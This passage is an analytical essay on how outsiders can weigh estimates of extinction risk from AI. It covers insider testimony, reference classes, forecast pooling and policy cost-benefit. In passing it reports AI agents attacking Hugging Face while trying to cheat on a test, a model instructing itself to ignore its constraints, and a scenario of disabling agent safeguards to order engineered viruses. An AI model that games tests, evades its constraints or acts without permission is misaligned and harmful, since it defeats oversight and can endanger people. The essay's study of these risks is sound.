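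The three companies have thousands of employees between them. If only one in a hundred thought extinction a serious possibility, Palisade could still have found twelve to interview, so the videos are almost no evidence of what most insiders think. They do show that some people at these companies are frightened, but another organisation could have filmed a dozen people with different views. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and compared claims that aren't to religious arguments. She also pointed out that nuclear facilities aren't connected to the public internet, which limits how an AI could reach the controls.

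The interviews are more useful for the speakers' reasons than for their numbers. Nanda says he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk, which explains how someone can hold his view and keep his job. Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind tells viewers they should absolutely distrust what she says because the company pays her. Viewers should probably distrust it despite her candour, since someone who wanted to seem trustworthy might say the same thing.

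### What insiders can see

The best reason to listen to insiders is that they work with models the public has not seen. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reply that this access gives insiders no special evidence about extinction. Both claims can be true. A researcher with an unreleased model can find out how well it writes code, whether it deceives its testers, and how much it speeds up work on its successor. But those findings don't show what would happen if a system much more capable than people were out of control.

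Much of this private evidence becomes public fairly quickly. In September 2026 OpenAI announced new cases of misbehaviour by its models, including an unreleased one that had instructed itself to ignore its normal constraints. The two developments that changed Amodei's mind are also public, so outsiders can read the reports and judge for themselves.

Insiders' surroundings can mislead them, too. In 2025 Eli Pariser attended a conference in Berkeley of about 350 company leaders, scientists, activists and officials. He reports in *What I Saw Around The Curve* that a senior official said AI models now wrote 90% of the code at one leading company. Another participant told him that the companies get such results on fairly rigid, well-specified jobs, with the world's best experts on hand to adapt the models, and so underestimate how hard it will be to use AI as widely elsewhere. At the same conference,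 Kapoor and the lead author of AI 2027, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman, agreed that AI might advance quickly in the short term. They disagreed about what would happen after that, which neither could have inside information about.

Insiders also disagree about the matters they know best. About 58% of Anthropic's staff expected its Claude models to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2027. Zvi thinks the figure should have been above 95%. If company staff turn out to make such forecasts much better than outsiders, their private knowledge will deserve more weight, at least on questions about capability.

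Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, says that the company has no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one. This is important inside knowledge, because outsiders might reasonably assume that a company that takes the danger seriously has a plan, perhaps a secret one. Hubinger would know if it did, and he has no obvious commercial motive for saying otherwise while his employer prepares to sell shares. He could still be too pessimistic about how soon a solution will come, but outsiders should believe him that there is no plan now.

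How much insiders' knowledge should change an outsider's estimate of the risk depends on what the outsider thinks about the steps that nobody has seen. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years, a 30% chance that people then fail to control it, and a 20% chance that this failure leads to extinction. They would put the overall risk at 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 1.2%. If insiders convinced them to raise the first figure to 60% and the second to 50%, the risk would rise fivefold to 6%, even though nobody had offered any evidence about the last step. But someone who puts the last step at 0.1% would still put the risk of extinction at only 0.1%, even if insiders convinced them that superintelligence was certain to arrive and escape control.

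## How far social scientists can rely on their own intuitions

Whether a system that escaped control would kill everyone depends partly on how people and governments would react, and social scientists know more about that than engineers do. In a 2026 post, the economist Scott Sumner discussed the problem outsiders face in judging the risk, and Hanania wrote an essay in response. Three years earlier, the newsletter *AI #14* had described Sumner as "not buying the hype".

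Sumner's post includes a 2022 chart on which experts' probabilities of extinction by 2100 run from 0.1% to 100%. Hanania notes that the answers are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold step has the same width. So about a third of the experts said less than 1%, a third said between 1% and 10%, and a third said more. An exactly even spread has a median of about 3.2% and a mean of about 14.5%. People who chose an order of magnitude at random would produce the same median and mean, which are close to the 3% median of the XPT's AI experts and the 15.7% mean in Grace's 2022 survey. An outsider who sees this may well prefer to rely on a general sense of how societies behave.

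### What the study of society adds

Economists have good historical reasons to doubt alarming predictions about machines. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, describes how David Ricardo at first welcomed the Industrial Revolution but later feared mass unemployment and political unrest. Machines did take over the jobs he had in mind, but a larger share of people of prime working age had jobs in 2026 than in any year except 2000. AI researchers could easily make Ricardo's mistake of correctly predicting what a technology will do but misjudging its effect on society.

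In *The Education of a Doomer*, Borretti (2026) describes relying on the historical record of automation, in which machines took over 99% of the jobs people did in 1790 without causing mass unemployment. He was generally optimistic about AI before he became extremely concerned. The record is weaker evidence about AI than it looks, because displaced workers moved into work that machines couldn't do. It is even weaker evidence about extinction, which has little to do with the labour market.

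Social scientists also know how slowly new technologies spread. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes a keynote by the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects AI to raise economic growth only from about 2% to about 2.5% a year because of human bottlenecks. Scott Alexander is far more worried about AI but accepts part of this. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he notes that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. He gives an even chance that AI will take less than ten years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge work jobs to doing half of them, and sees regulation as the main reason it might take longer.

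But Alexander also gives an even chance that AI will surpass the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields within four years of the same starting point. If he is right, offices will still be adopting the earlier systems when the superhuman ones arrive. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly at all.

Slow adoption protects people from some dangers more than others. Alexander thinks an AI takeover would probably require both superhuman ability and wide adoption, because an AI system could hardly take over an economy that barely used AI. But someone who wants to design a virus needs only one capable system and access to a laboratory. So Cowen could be right about growth even if the risk of catastrophe were high.

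The economist Noah Smith argues that institutions rarely act on a large danger until a small version of it has happened. The US authorities began to watch purchases of fertiliser only after Timothy McVeigh had used it in a bomb, though anyone who knew some chemistry could have foreseen the danger. The events of September 2026 seem to fit this pattern. Smith points out in Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that Hinton, Kokotajlo and others had left their companies with much the same warning as Coxon, and that surveys had shown for years how many researchers were worried. The public took notice only after AI agents had attacked Hugging Face and AI had solved a famous mathematical problem. Senator Bernie Sanders was soon drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences. Smith isn't sure which event made the difference, or whether either did.

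Smith's rule is comforting if smaller disasters come before larger ones, but it also implies that governments will be unprepared if the first serious disaster is an existential one.

All these regularities come from studying people, and tools that do nothing until someone uses them. Laws restrain burglars because burglars fear prison, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face had no such fear. Governments can still punish the companies that run such agents, and this will work for as long as the companies can switch them off. An economist may have an excellent sense of how far incentives and laws can restrain people, and it may still be no guide to what happens once companies can't switch the agents off. Experience has had no chance to correct economists' intuitions about that situation, so those intuitions don't meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for being trustworthy.

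### Which past cases count

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker complained in 2023 that discussions of AI extinction were "unmoored" from psychology, sociology and the history of technology. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him and calls him harsh but close to the blogger's own view. His complaint assumes that history offers a fairly clear lesson for AI, but that depends on which part of history one consults. Hyperdimensional's *2023* asks whether AI is "a new thing under the sun" or fits the pattern of earlier technologies.

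Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* puts AI in a line of nine inventions, from the printing press and railways to recombinant DNA and automated financial trading. All of them needed rules and none ended humanity. An old formula by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns such a record into a probability. If d of n past cases ended in disaster, the chance that the next one will is

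(d + 1) / (n + 2)

With no disasters among nine technologies, this gives 1/11, or about 9%, which is much higher than most people would expect from such a peaceful record. Getting down to 0.1% would take 998 harmless technologies. Anyone can find that many by counting bicycles and zips, but only by assuming that AI resembles a zip in the ways that matter. (Laplace's formula treats every rate of disaster as equally likely at the start. A sceptic can reasonably begin with a lower expectation, but then the low answer comes mostly from that expectation and hardly at all from the nine technologies.)

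People who expect the worst, like the concerned group in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, draw on natural history. Hyperdimensional's *Let's talk about AI x-risk* compares superintelligence with humans' leap ahead of chimpanzees and other hominids, which brought mass death to other species. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a historian counted six meetings between a more capable species and a less capable one, and that the less capable one went extinct in four of them. Laplace's formula would then give a probability of 5/8, or about 63%, that the next such meeting would also end in extinction.

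This comparison has weaknesses too. Mammoths did not design human beings, test them for years or train them to be helpful. Many less capable species, including chimpanzees, have also survived alongside us. And people sometimes die in such encounters for reasons unrelated to intelligence, as many Native Americans did from smallpox.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, makes a more dismissive comparison. He told Yascha Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, that he would rank extinction by AI with the possibility of aliens landing tomorrow. *AI as Normal Technology* likewise observes that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. Neither danger has a precedent, but people are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to develop AI, and no similar effort is making an alien landing more likely.

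One reader of Astral Codex Ten objects that people can always find, after the fact, some group, measure or period that fits their theory. The natural remedy is to choose past cases that resemble AI in the features that would make it dangerous or safe, but the two sides disagree about which features those are. People who think AI will remain a tool will compare it with other tools, while those who think it will pursue its own goals will compare it with other creatures, so each side assumes most of its conclusion when it chooses a comparison.

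An outsider could refuse to choose and give each comparison some weight. Suppose the record of technologies implies a risk of 0.1% and the record of species implies 50%. (Both are again invented.) Someone who gives the species a weight of 10% gets

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.09%

A weight of 1% gives an answer of about 0.6%. To reach the XPT experts' 3%, a person would need to give the species a weight of about 6%, and to reach the superforecasters' 0.38%, a weight of about 0.6%. Hardly anyone could explain why they favour one of those weights over the other, and nothing in a social scientist's training settles the choice.

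### What survivors cannot observe

Every prediction of human extinction that has come due has been wrong, but that is a weak reason for calm, because nobody would be alive to record one that came true. Suppose 1,000 planets have each faced five supposed threats of extinction. If each threat carried a real risk of 10%, about 590 planets would survive all five (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59). If each carried a risk of 0.1%, about 995 would. In both cases, historians on every surviving planet would report that all five predictions had failed.

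Philosophers disagree about whether those historians can learn anything from their own survival. Some think they can't, because they could not have observed anything else. Others compare them to a prisoner who survives a firing squad because every shot missed. He couldn't have observed his own death either, but he may reasonably suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. If the second group is right, survival favours the lower risk by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7 (995 to 590).

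When a predicted disaster is too small to wipe out humanity, its failure to happen is real evidence that clever people exaggerate such dangers. If the mass unemployment Ricardo warned of had happened, people would be around to remember it. Humanity's long survival, however, is almost no evidence about AI, because people have never lived alongside machines more capable than themselves. They would have survived until now even if such machines were certain to kill them.

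### Noah Smith's tenfold revision

In a December 2025 interview, Noah Smith put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 0.1%. By March 2026 his figure was about 10%, and Liron Shapira, in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, celebrated the change as a rare case of a prominent intellectual changing his mind. But the later figure covers the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. Smith says he would previously have given collapse perhaps 1%, and the tenfold rise is measured from that figure. He declined to say how likely it was that survivors would never rebuild, so his 10% is not an estimate of existential catastrophe.

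His opinion of superintelligence hardly changed. He still thinks it would have little reason to kill anyone, and Smith, in *My thoughts on AI safety*, likewise says that he is not very afraid of it. But his view of the danger changed after he saw what AI agents could do. He decided that very capable AI would resemble an obedient genie before it resembled a god, and that the danger lay in what people would ask it to do. In his main scenario, an angry teenager disables the safeguards on AI agents and tells them to set up a shell company, design versions of COVID with a long incubation period and a very high death rate, and order them from a laboratory.

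Much of this looks like openness to evidence. Smith can say what he had overlooked and what would lower his estimate again, such as proof that a virus like that is extremely hard to make or that an agent's safeguards are extremely hard to disable. He also volunteers that, on his theory, agents that disobey their users make him less worried, because a murderer can't rely on them and their misbehaviour warns everyone else. Amodei took the attack on Hugging Face, a few months later, as a reason to be more worried. Both reactions make sense, because Smith mainly fears people who use AI, while Amodei was thinking of AI that acts without permission.

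Smith's method for arriving at 10% is less impressive. He asked several leading AI models, whose first answers were about 1.5%, and says he "badgered" them until they reached 10%. Arguing in only one direction, and stopping once the answer has moved far enough, mainly shows how easily a model's answer can be moved. He couldn't push the models much higher, which is slight evidence against a much higher figure. He then looked at a 2023 study of AI forecasters, saw that their answers clustered around 0% and 10%, and concluded that people should act as if the second cluster was right. An outsider who averages Smith's figure with the forecasters' would therefore count some of their answers twice.

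A sound estimate should equal the weighted average of the estimates that might later replace it, so a jump of this size should be rare. Someone at 1% should have at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 10%, since a larger chance would by itself push the average above 1%. Smith's jump could easily be one of those rare cases. But if most economists who say 1% followed him, that would mean their 1% had been too low from the start.

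Other published revisions went in both directions. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* raises its writer's estimate from 3.38% about a year earlier. That earlier figure began as 37.5%, the product of separate probabilities for 11 claims, but the writer cut it by more than a factor of ten because it "seemed far too high". *My AI vibes are shifting* describes feeling somewhat less worried than before, and a reader asks why the considerations listed there should take the risk from 5% down to 1%. Richard Smith (2026, *(Somewhat) More Optimistic*), who is writing a book on extinction by AI, grew more hopeful between December 2025 and March 2026, while his namesake grew more alarmed over the same three months of AI news.

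A fall from 5% to 1% is easier to explain than a rise from 1% to 10%, because a danger correctly put at 5% fails to occur 19 times out of 20. But estimates have moved in both directions, which suggests that people are reacting less to the news than to whichever scenario they have in mind. This seems to have happened to Noah Smith, whose earlier figure covered one kind of disaster, though he gave it as his estimate for all of them. His training in economics did not prevent the mistake and had little to do with the correction, which depended on considering agents and viruses. Smith admits that he is no expert in biology and learned much of what he knows about such viruses from AI models. When an economist gives a low p(doom), it is worth asking which dangers it covers.

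### Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate because he was angry about Pinker's comments on people who fear AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling formal debates a spectator sport that rewards quick put-downs. He denied having insulted Alexander but stood by his view that most stories of AI doom are preposterous. Alexander answered with his own open letter, and Pinker replied at length in November.

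Pinker thinks people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to machines that know everything. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his letter, he also thinks the best-known story of doom confuses intelligence with a desire to dominate. In that story, an AI told to make paperclips sacrifices humanity to make more of them.

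Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the word means exactly, and that if such progress continues, AI will eventually pass human level. He cites research in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on tests of subjects as different as grammar and software engineering. He also mentions a joke paper from 2017 which argued that no machine can be larger than a human because size has many dimensions (a snake is both longer and shorter than a person), even though a cruise ship is bigger than a human in every way that matters.

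Alexander's argument is stronger, because a system can be better than people at everything without being equally good at everything. His 80% figure does leave some room for Pinker's uneven mechanisms, since the remaining 20% of the variation corresponds to a typical deviation of √0.2, or about 0.45 standard deviations, on any one test. Continued progress would eventually close a gap of that size.

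Pinker's point about experiments is stronger, and Alexander partly accepts it. In *My AI Opinions* he says that new technology normally requires a lot of tinkering, so even a brilliant system might have to wait for people to adopt one generation of inventions before it could develop the next. This limits how fast AI could transform the world, but it wouldn't make a superhuman system safe.

The two also dispute Pinker's record. Alexander says that in 2019, 2022 and 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would become much more intelligent than it already was. The 2022 discussion was an email exchange that included the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022) that Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. GPT-3's successors soon stopped making those blunders, such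 as failing to add one trophy to two. In 2023 Pinker noticed that AI models could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening had been alive in the afternoon, and wrote "I doubt it will improve exponentially".

That sentence claims less than a prediction that AI would stop improving. But the length of the tasks AI can complete has since grown exponentially, so the claim has held up poorly on at least one measure. IT之家 reports that Pinker now admits he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them.

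Pinker made these mistakes because he doubted that intelligence was one thing, and so doubted that bigger models would be better at everything. The failed predictions are evidence against that argument, but not against his claim that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, which played no part in them. The attack on Hugging Face is more relevant to that claim. As far as anyone knows, the agents had no wish to dominate and were mainly trying to cheat on a test. This supports Pinker's claim, but the attack also shows that AI can do serious harm without such a wish. Pinker lists unrestrained agents among the dangers he takes seriously, along with bioterrorism and cyberattacks, so he and Alexander are closer on the near future than their tone suggests.

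Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes AI 2027, a scenario Alexander co-wrote in which an AI system kills almost everyone with biological weapons. He remarks that the scenario's writers called 2027 the most likely year, which was then about six weeks away. But in the passage he quotes, the killing happens in mid-2030, so 2027 presumably refers to the arrival of the powerful AI. Alexander himself gives only a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge work jobs will exist by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2034, so the start of 2027 without such AI would be only weak evidence against his forecasts.

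Pinker has a stronger case when he asks where Alexander gets his probability of extinction, which is between one in five and one in three. Alexander calls one of his supporting estimates, for how soon humans could no longer stop a hostile AI, a "hand-wavey attempt" to multiply some of his other numbers. He also moved his dates later for what he calls "cowardly Outside View reasons", meaning that some clever people disagree with him. But Pinker has no better measurements to support his confidence that the stories are preposterous.

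An outsider who knows one of these men will probably find him persuasive. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence as a "Magical Potion"*, Hanania says that talking to Pinker and the economist Robin Hanson considerably changed his views on AI doom. He says he already knew both men and considers them two of the smartest people who reject the idea. Someone who was friends with Alexander and Aaronson instead might have read the same arguments and changed their views in the opposite direction.

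### Expertise in forecasting

Philip Tetlock's opinion is worth hearing for a different reason: he has spent decades measuring who forecasts well. He worked on the XPT and now on AIRO, so he evidently thinks the danger from AI is worth measuring. He could reasonably think so whether he put the risk at 0.1% or at 20%.

His research is useful for judging other people's estimates, though some of its best-known conclusions are open to dispute. Critics point out that the comparison most often cited as evidence of superforecasters' advantage over specialists used different methods to combine each group's forecasts, which may explain part of that advantage.

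Knowing how to forecast is also different from knowing about the thing forecast. A researcher who has studied thousands of diagnoses can tell a patient which hospital makes the fewest mistakes, but can't necessarily read the patient's scan. Conversely, a reader of Astral Codex Ten points out that stock-pickers know far more about shares than most people and still do no better than chance. Part of the reason, as the reader notes, is that other investors would quickly copy any stock-picker who did better, and nothing similar happens with forecasts of extinction. Good forecasters usually start from similar past cases and adjust, but this doesn't help much when people disagree about which cases are similar. If Tetlock gave a probability of extinction by AI, it would deserve about as much weight as one from any careful person who had read widely on the subject and was unusually alert to overconfidence.

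## Whether the estimates can be combined, and whether policy should use them

An outsider who can't tell whose estimate to trust could average them all, but different ways of averaging give very different answers. In the adversarial collaboration of 2023, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The arithmetic mean of these two figures is about 10%.

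Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. For two estimates, this means converting each to odds, multiplying the odds together and taking the square root. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012, so the result is

√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173

This corresponds to a probability of 1.7%, about a sixth of the arithmetic mean.

The median of two estimates is their arithmetic mean. In a larger group split into two camps, the median can jump when one person changes their estimate. If 51 people say 0.12% and 50 say 20%, the median is 0.12%. If one of the 51 switches to 20%, the median becomes 20%.

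A fourth option is to give some people more weight. If the sceptics count double, perhaps because most of them are superforecasters with good records, the arithmetic mean falls to 6.7% and the geometric mean to 0.7%. But the organisers would have got the same averages by inviting 22 sceptics with these views instead of eleven. The sceptics' records also do little to justify the extra weight, since the XPT's more accurate participants were about as worried as the rest.

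### What each rule assumes

The two means differ mainly in how much very low estimates affect them. If the sceptics had said one in a million, the arithmetic mean would still be 10%, but the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to 0.05%. Whether such a large drop is sensible depends on why the sceptics gave such a low figure.

Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example in which the geometric mean is sensible. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and seen nothing, so she gives it 0.04% and splits the rest evenly between the other two. Another expert has done the same with the second bed. The monster is almost certainly under the third, but the arithmetic mean gives that bed only 50%. The geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 100%, gives it about 95%, because one expert's very low estimate for a bed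 lowers the geometric mean much more than the arithmetic mean.

The arithmetic mean is better when one expert is right and nobody knows which. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this case. If the true probability is equally likely to be 10% or 1%, the overall probability is the arithmetic mean, 5.5%, not the geometric mean. But a reader of the post points out that one absurdly high estimate can ruin the arithmetic mean. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten, the arithmetic mean is about 1%, which would make the ticket a bargain. The geometric mean has the same weakness with absurdly low estimates.

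Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, think the arithmetic mean can fairly represent a group's opinions but is not a good way to combine what its members know. One reason is that the result depends on whether the estimates are averaged before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose both camps learn something that doubles the odds of catastrophe. The concerned group goes from 20% to 33.3% and the sceptics from 0.12% to 0.24%, so the new mean is 16.8%. Averaging the original estimates first and then doubling the odds gives 18.3%. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 3.4% either way.

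The mismatch disappears if the outsider also changes the weights. News that makes catastrophe more likely is less surprising to someone who already expected one, so the outsider should trust the concerned group a little more after hearing it. With that correction, the arithmetic mean is also 18.3%. The objection therefore applies to arithmetic means with fixed weights, and much less to an outsider trying to work out which group is right.

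The geometric mean also has a consistency problem, because the combined probability of catastrophe can change when the question lists more alternatives, even if nobody's own estimate of catastrophe changes. Suppose the concerned group divides its remaining 80% evenly between a good future and a mediocre one, while the sceptics put 90% on the good future and 9.88% on the mediocre one. Taking the geometric mean for each of the three outcomes, and rescaling the results to add up to 100%, gives a 1.9% chance of catastrophe instead of 1.7%.

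All these rules give an answer between the lowest estimate and the highest, which can be a mistake when people have separate evidence. Neyman imagines a coin with an unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at the start. Two experts each see it land heads once, and each puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The right combined answer is 2/3 if they saw the same toss, but 3/4 if they saw different tosses. Forecasters use the term "extremizing" for moving a combined estimate further from the starting point, which here is 1/2.

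With wholly separate evidence, the right method is to multiply the two sets of odds and divide by the odds that both experts started from. (This assumes that each piece of evidence is independent once the truth is fixed.) For AI risk, the answer would then depend almost entirely on the starting point:

| Shared starting estimate | Combined estimate from 20% and 0.12% |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 23% |
| 1% | 2.9% |
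| 10% | 0.27% |

In the top row, the result is higher than either camp's estimate, because someone who moved from 0.1% to 0.12% has found slight evidence of danger. Nobody knows which row to use, and the two camps probably never shared a starting estimate.

The participants shared much of their evidence, since they spent eight weeks discussing the same arguments. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) finds that the more information experts share, the less one should extremize their average forecast. Sometimes one should pull the average back towards the starting point instead. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) likewise finds that teams of superforecasters, who pool what they know before answering, need little or no extremizing.

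Neyman reports that the geometric mean typically beats the arithmetic mean on real forecasts. This is good evidence for using the geometric mean on questions such as whether a government will fall by June, where one forecaster may have read something the others missed. On extinction by AI, however, the two camps started from different reference classes, and neither had direct evidence to settle the question. That resembles the case where one of two views is right and nobody knows which, so the arithmetic mean seems more defensible here.

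The average of 10% depends on giving each camp an even chance of being right. Someone who gives the concerned camp a 10% chance gets 2.1%, and someone who gives it a 90% chance gets 18%. Averaging therefore mostly leaves the original difficulty of deciding how much to trust each camp.

### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on these probabilities, however they are combined. They published the argument in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in 2024 and reissued it in autumn 2026, saying that the newer estimates were no more rigorous. In their view, forecasters can persuade a sceptic in only three ways: with past frequencies, with a model of how the event would come about, or by appealing to their own judgement.

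Past frequencies work well for car insurance. An insurer that used data on different drivers might change its estimate by 20%, which is close enough to set a price. Political events are harder to estimate this way. When Greece seemed likely to leave the eurozone in 2015, Tetlock pointed out that a forecaster could compare this with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think that extinction by AI is much further from any precedent. Animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution may be instructive, but neither shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

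A good model can make up for missing precedents, as it does for asteroids. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. Data from nuclear weapons tests help to show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. For AI, the nearest equivalents are estimates of when computers will match the human brain. These rest on much shakier assumptions and don't cover whether people would keep control of AI.

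The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement, and the XPT's participants still disagreed widely after months of work. A quarter of its AI experts put extinction by AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters were at or below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written explanations and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. In one scenario, an AI accidentally kills everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. A good forecasting record does little to show whose judgement to trust, because exaggerating tiny risks barely worsens a forecaster's score.

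They argue that these particular judgements contain too little information to act on, though they don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability. They are right that nobody has a frequency or a tested model to base an estimate on, but that alone doesn't make the judgements worthless.

They are less convincing when they argue that the estimates are probably too high. One of their reasons is that the logarithmic score penalizes overly low forecasts so heavily that an unsure forecaster should report the upper end of their range. But they acknowledge in a note that a forecaster who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5% gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, 2.55%. That is also the right figure for cost-benefit analysis, so reporting it doesn't exaggerate the risk. They mention that forecasters might have reasons to guess too low, but leave those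 reasons out because the people who want restrictions cite high estimates.

### Who has to justify what

Their other argument is that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Publishing the weights of an AI model lets anyone run and modify it. If a government forbade companies to do this, many firms and researchers would lose something valuable, and the government would owe them an explanation. "The median expert said 3%" is a poor explanation, because nobody can examine how the median expert arrived at that number.

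This is a strong objection to citing a survey as the reason for a law, but a weaker one to a law based on evidence people can inspect. A minister could describe what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face and explain why more capable agents might do worse, without mentioning a probability. People would still disagree, but they could dispute the evidence and the reasoning.

The objection also assumes that restrictions need justifying but building AI does not. A company that builds something with a real chance of killing its neighbours also limits their freedom, without asking for their consent. Most countries make drug companies show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, even though this delays useful drugs. Car makers, by contrast, may sell new models under general safety rules without proving that each will do more good than harm. Readers who think advanced AI is more like a new drug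 will want its makers to show that it is safe, while those who think it is more like a new car will side with Narayanan and Kapoor. Risk estimates can't settle which comparison is right, although someone who puts the risk at 20% will more readily accept the comparison with drugs.

### Can a government do without a number?

In a debate with the podcaster Eli Goldfine, Shapira argued that governments have to decide something, and that any decision implies a view of the probability. Goldfine expects superintelligence by 2032 but thinks nobody can estimate the chance of doom because there is no reference class. Shapira, who puts the chance at 50%, answered that one could make the same objection to estimating the probability of anything.

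A calculation shows what a refusal to act implies. (Apart from the size of the world's population, its figures are invented.) Value each of the world's 8.3 billion lives at $1 million, so that extinction would cost $8,300 trillion. A safety programme costs $0.2 trillion and would cut the risk by a tenth. It is worth the money if

0.1 × p × 8,300 > 0.2

which means any p above 0.024%. A government that accepts these figures and still turns the programme down is behaving as though the risk were below 0.024%, whether or not an official ever writes that down.

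But officials may turn the measure down because they doubt that it would work. If it cut the risk by only a thousandth, it would be worth buying only if p(doom) were above 2.4%. An outsider who sees the refusal can't tell whether they doubted the risk or the remedy. The decision therefore implies a limit only on some combination of the risk, the remedy and the stakes, which is much less informative than an estimate of p(doom).

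Even critics of these estimates find it hard to avoid using them. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that this is about a thousand times the level they would comfortably call techno-optimism, which implies a limit of about 0.015%. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could know this if the uncertainty is as deep as they claim. They promise to argue the point later, but their essay does not answer the question.

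### When 1% and 10% lead to different policies

Another reply is that the exact number hardly matters, because a 1% and a 10% chance of extinction are both intolerable. One of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration took this view. It holds for cheap measures but not for expensive ones.

The calculation can also include a second policy, a long halt to the development of the most capable systems. We assume that it would halve the risk and cost $100 trillion in lost growth, somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year. The table gives the net benefit of each policy in trillions of dollars.

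| Risk without either policy | Safety programme | Long halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.8 | −95.0 |
| 1% | 8.1 | −58.5 |
| 1.7% | 13.9 | −29.5 |
| 10% | 82.8 | 315.0 |
| 20% | 165.8 | 730.0 |

The safety programme is worth funding in every row. The halt would be a costly mistake at a risk of 1%, but it overtakes the safety programme at about 3% and is clearly the better policy at 10%. The rows for 1.7% and 10% are the geometric and arithmetic means of the same two estimates, so if a government relied on an average, its policy would depend on which mean it used.

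These figures are not a recommendation. If the halt cost a tenth as much, it would be the better policy at 1% as well. If its only effect were to let a less careful country take the lead, it might raise the risk.

Counting future people would change the result far more. If humanity's survival would allow a million times as many people to live as are alive now, the halt becomes the better policy at a risk of three in 100 million, a threshold that almost any estimate would exceed. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. Their worry is fair, because with stakes that large, a guess that the halt would raise the risk by one chance in a million could outweigh every ordinary drawback and benefit, and nobody can estimate the risk that precisely.

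Economists have reached firm conclusions without assuming infinite stakes. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) model a benevolent planner who chooses for humanity among futures that range from vast wealth to extinction after an AI takeover. In their model, even a low risk of catastrophe justifies large spending on AI safety, and if the planner can't reduce the risk of extinction to zero, it may be better not to develop the technology.

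Whether to build AI at all depends on how much good extra wealth can do. If extinction scores 0, life today 80 and the best possible life 100, then building AI that leads either to the best life or to extinction is worthwhile only if the risk of extinction is below 20%, because at 20% the expected score is 0.8 × 100 = 80, the same as today. If there is no ceiling on how good life can be, and AI could bring a life worth 10,000, the gamble is worthwhile at any risk below 99.2%. Growiec and Prettner consider a ceiling more realistic. They find that the gamble can be attractive only without one, and that even then a planner would pay a great deal to make extinction less likely.

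Their result shows that a lower risk would be very valuable, but not that governments know how to lower it by spending money. The finding that the world spends too little on AI safety holds only if more spending would make AI safer, and economists can't establish that from a model of growth.

### Forecasts that assume somebody will act

A forecast of catastrophe includes a forecast of what people will do to prevent it. Imagine that a forecaster puts the risk at 0.1% if governments regulate AI strictly and 5% if they don't, and is 80% confident that they will. Her overall estimate is

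0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.08%

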